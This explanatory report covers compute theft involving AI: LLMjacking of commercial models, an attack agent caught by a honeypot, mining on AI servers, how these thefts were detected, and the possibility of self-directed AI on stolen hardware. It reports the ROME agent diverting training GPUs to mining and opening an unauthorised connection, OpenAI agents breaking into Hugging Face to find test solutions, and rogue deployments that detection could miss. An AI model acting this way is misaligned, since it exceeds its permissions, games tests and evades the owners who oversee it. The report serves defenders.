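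The machine had run for about nine hours. Blackpanda copied its disk and found no malware, stolen data or cryptominer. The intruder had never installed anything on it, so a detector for the workload signature of mining or inference would have had nothing to detect.

The intruder had also switched on an AI service and created keys for it, so Blackpanda inferred that they wanted computing power for AI. That inference is reasonable, though the machine itself could have been used for either cryptomining or AI. The case study advertises Blackpanda's subscription, which gives the company a reason to present its response as quick and successful.

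Other records supported the finding. The logs showed activity under an employee's name with no matching sign-in, because the intruder had reused that employee's live login session. The intruder had also read billing pages in several projects, which Blackpanda interprets as an attempt to work out how much computing power they could use before anyone noticed. A request to start an identical machine in the company's production environment was refused because the stolen account lacked the necessary rights. Refused requests like this appear in logs even though they put no load on a processor.

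### Stolen access to commercial models

Much of the recent reporting concerns commercial models, which run on hardware the victim never sees. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (November 2026) draws on cases handled by Mandiant, its incident-response business. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes its main figures of more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day, and up to $1 million at some organisations before they cut off access. The victims included financial, retail, technology and transport companies.

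*Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports several incidents in which intruders used AI services that the victim had never switched on. Any use of those services was therefore abnormal, and an alert for their activation would have been enough to detect the intruders. Sugue also describes an intruder who kept creating and deleting accounts while watching the victim's bill. Switching between them would make the use harder to trace to one account, but each new account adds an entry to the cloud provider's log.

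*Google Put Numbers on LLMjacking* (Duggan, 2026) describes a reseller that made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours, an average of at least 17 a second, and left the victim with nearly $1 million in costs. Its customers paid about $60 a month for unlimited use. At that price, $1 million in revenue would require more than 16,000 monthly subscriptions, so the reseller probably earned far less than the victim lost.

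The press accounts measure these thefts by their cost but don't include what first alerted the victims. They also differ on speed. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* describes six-figure costs within six minutes, whereas the Google passage Muncaster quotes refers to "a matter of hours".

Google contrasts these sudden charges with the gradual costs of cryptojacking. In 2024, the security company Sysdig said, according to MSSP Alert, that the extra CPU load from mining is easy to identify, while stolen model access is hard to detect. Both can be right, because stolen model access can greatly increase the victim's bill without adding any load to the victim's machines. Neither comparison covers a model running on stolen hardware.

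An illicit agent would also cost its victim much less than these resellers did. If a cloud provider charged $5 an hour for a GPU, an agent that needed only one would add $120 a day, or about $44,000 a year. A company with a cloud bill in the millions could easily overlook that.

Heavy normal use can hide a large theft. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, disclosed that an intruder stole one of its keys in March 2026 and used it for three weeks, consuming credits that would have cost about $600,000, or nearly $29,000 a day. METR often runs large evaluations, so staff were accustomed to high usage and to error messages about exceeding limits. An AI company had provided the credits free of charge, so there was no bill, and METR couldn't set a spending limit on the key.

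METR eventually recognised that the increase in usage didn't come from any evaluation. To do so, it had to compare the usage with its record of planned work, much as the administrator of a shared cluster compares busy GPUs with job records.

*Your AI Evaluator Holds Keys Worth Stealing* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an intruder who obtained 29 keys in October through an inactive account at Comet, a company that makes tools for testing AI applications. An AI provider noticed unusual activity and alerted Comet.

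### An agent that borrows other people's models

An intruder who hijacks a model server can use its model without having to install one. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) summarises an October 2026 report by the security company Symantec on an agent built to do this. The agent looks for model servers that anyone on the internet can reach, then uses them to plan attacks on other machines. Its instructions cover stealing credentials and installing miners, and allow it to take up to 100,000 steps without human approval.

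If the hijacked model runs on its owner's hardware, this is an illicit agent in the sense used here. It would show up there only as extra GPU activity. If each step took 5.6 seconds of GPU work and a ten-second wait, as in the earlier RTX 3090 example, the full 100,000 steps would take about 18 days and keep the GPU busy for six and a half of them. That would stand out on a forgotten test server but could go unnoticed in the normal load of a busy one.

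The misuse would be easier to spot in the request log, because the captured request included about 74 tool definitions for tasks such as scanning the internet and controlling infected machines. Few legitimate users would send such definitions to a company's model.

Symantec caught the agent with a honeypot, a decoy that imitates an unprotected AI service. The operators sent the decoy their entire prompt, expecting a real model to follow it. A day later, a request from another address contained a script, apparently written for camera servers, for installing XMRig. Symantec recorded both requests without running them, so the case shows what the operators intended but not how the agent would have performed on a victim's hardware.

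The operators intend to use a victim's language model to plan attacks that install cryptominers on other victims' machines. The miners could expose the campaign, since their steady load and connections to mining pools are easier to recognise than a few extra requests to the model.

### Why intruders still mine on AI servers

Intruders still mine cryptocurrency on the AI infrastructure they break into. PoeLLM, a botnet (a network of compromised machines under common control) of more than 3,400 servers, mined on AI infrastructure and became publicly known in October 2026. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, August 2026) describes attacks on exposed AI systems in which Microsoft saw both credential theft and mining. Some of the intruders entered through LiteLLM, a gateway that passes an organisation's requests to different AI models.

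A gateway often runs on an ordinary server, because the models it contacts run elsewhere. The server may have no GPU, but its CPU can mine Monero, and it may hold keys to commercial models. An intruder can therefore both steal the keys and mine on the CPU.

Even on a server with a GPU, mining is the simpler way to make money. The network pays for hashes automatically, whereas someone who sells inference needs customers, a way to charge them and a service that stays online. The resellers in Google's November report built gateways and storefronts to sell inference, and they offered access to leading commercial models. An intruder who installs an open-weight model has a less attractive product, since customers can download it themselves.

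Mining also divides easily among machines. Each of 3,400 servers can test its own nonces, and losing one barely affects the others. If the same servers ran one large language model together, they would have to pass intermediate results to each other for every token, which would be very slow over the internet.

These reasons apply to criminals who want money. UNC6508 is a spy group, and a private model may be worth more to it than the coins the same GPU could earn. According to Muncaster, Google expects criminals to favour stolen model access over cryptojacking, but much of that activity would take place on AI companies' hardware, so it wouldn't necessarily lead to more models on stolen machines.

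### ROME, an agent that started mining

The best-known case of an AI system mining cryptocurrency without permission involved no intruder. It happened while a team affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba was training ROME, an agent that completes tasks by running commands and code. The team was using reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. The team's paper on ROME, *Let It Flow* (2025), describes the incident.

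Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic resembled cryptomining, and some consisted of attempts to reach other parts of the internal network. The team first treated this as an ordinary security incident, such as a configuration mistake or a break-in from outside.

The alerts recurred at irregular times over several training runs. The team compared their timestamps with system telemetry and training records, and found that the alerts coincided with periods when the agent was using tools and running code. The agent's logs showed that it had started the actions that triggered them. It had diverted GPUs from training to mining and opened an unauthorised connection to an outside machine, although neither action was in its task instructions.

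The logs are good evidence that the agent started the mining, but they don't show why it did so. The team regarded the behaviour as a side effect of reinforcement learning. Nothing in the account shows that the agent had a use for the coins or was trying to keep itself running.

Unlike an illicit agent's model, ROME's ran on its developers' own hardware with their permission, and only the mining was unauthorised. For a defender, the case is closest to a miner on a server that already runs models. Training keeps GPUs busy anyway, so high utilization would have been weak evidence of anything unusual, although slower training might eventually have prompted questions.

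If the agent had started a second language model instead of a miner, it would not have sent traffic to a mining pool. The firewall might still have flagged the other network activity, but the alerts would have lacked one of their clearest clues. Even with that clue, the team needed the agent's logs to trace the activity to the team's own model.

### What gave the thefts away

Five of these cases come with an explanation of how someone noticed.

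| Case | What the intruder or agent used | How long it lasted | What gave it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore logistics group | A new virtual machine, which ran nothing | About nine hours | Unrequested keys and accounts, and a machine that stood out on a billing report |
| METR | A key to commercial models | Three weeks | Usage that matched no evaluation |
| Comet | Keys to commercial models | Intruder active October 24–26 | An alert from an AI provider |
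| Symantec's honeypot | A decoy with no real model | Two requests, a day apart | The decoy's own record of requests |
| ROME | GPUs meant for training | Intermittent, over several runs | Firewall alerts, then the agent's logs |

Hardware load did not reveal any of the five cases, but this is weak evidence against hardware monitoring, which could not have worked in most of them. The stolen keys in the METR and Comet cases gave access to models on other companies' machines, Symantec's honeypot had no model to load, and the logistics group's virtual machine was idle. Only ROME ran an unauthorised workload on hardware that its owner could monitor, and the firewall detected it first.

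The cases are better evidence that it helps to know what activity to expect. The logistics group noticed keys that nobody had requested, and METR noticed usage that was not part of any evaluation. In both cases, the records would have looked normal to someone who didn't know the organisation's plans.

SiliconANGLE describes an intruder who set up a system of AI agents in a victim's cloud and harvested thousands of credentials in under six hours. A monthly bill would arrive far too late to stop such an operation, and even the logistics group's nine hours would have been enough to complete it.

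### The cases nobody reports

Public reports include only thefts that someone detected and chose to disclose. This selection effect can badly distort a comparison between mining and inference:

miners reported per model reported = true ratio of miners to models × (share of miners reported ÷ share of models reported)

Suppose illicit miners and illicit language models are equally common, but half of the miners and only one in 20 of the models ever appear in a report. The reports would then contain ten miners for every model. Because illicit inference is harder to find, a reader could wrongly conclude that it is rare.

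The selection also favours expensive cases. Duggan points out that Google doesn't give the number of incidents or victims, and that it chose which large cases to describe. The $1 million bills therefore can't be used to estimate the cost of a typical theft. A small model serving one agent would cost less and be less likely to be noticed or reported.

Honeypots avoid part of this problem because they record every attempt against them, including low-effort and failed ones. Symantec's received more than 127,000 outside requests, most of them from people or programs looking for exposed models, trying stolen keys or searching for configuration files. Techzine reports that another set of decoys recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, an average of 972 a day. These figures are evidence that intruders are looking for models to hijack, but they don't measure how many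 thefts succeed. A honeypot would also miss a group that uses stolen credentials to enter a particular research institution and installs its own model there.

Reported cases are also biased toward thefts that were found quickly. A theft that began in mid-2026 can appear in a report by the end of the year only if someone found it within a few months. If illicit models stay hidden as long as some of UNC6508's earlier intrusions did, many of those running in 2026 would not become public until 2027 or later.

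### Self-directed AI on stolen hardware

As of September 2026, there was no publicly known case of a self-directed AI sustaining itself on stolen hardware. SiliconANGLE reports that Google had not even seen a fully autonomous attack pipeline used against real targets. That may have changed, because the November edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes intruders as increasingly using autonomous multi-agent systems. But the intruder still chooses such a system's purpose, so its use wouldn't by itself be a case of self-directed AI.

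None of the known incidents meets all the conditions for such a case. In laboratory experiments, agents copied themselves because researchers told them to. ROME acted without instructions, but its model stayed on its developers' machines. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face without being told to, but The Decoder reports that they were looking for test solutions, not computing power. OpenAI took at least a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

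An AI could run without permission on its developer's own machines. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents inside leading AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. Such a deployment could use servers that run language models all day. Extra inference would look normal there, so the company would have to rely on its records of who had started each job.
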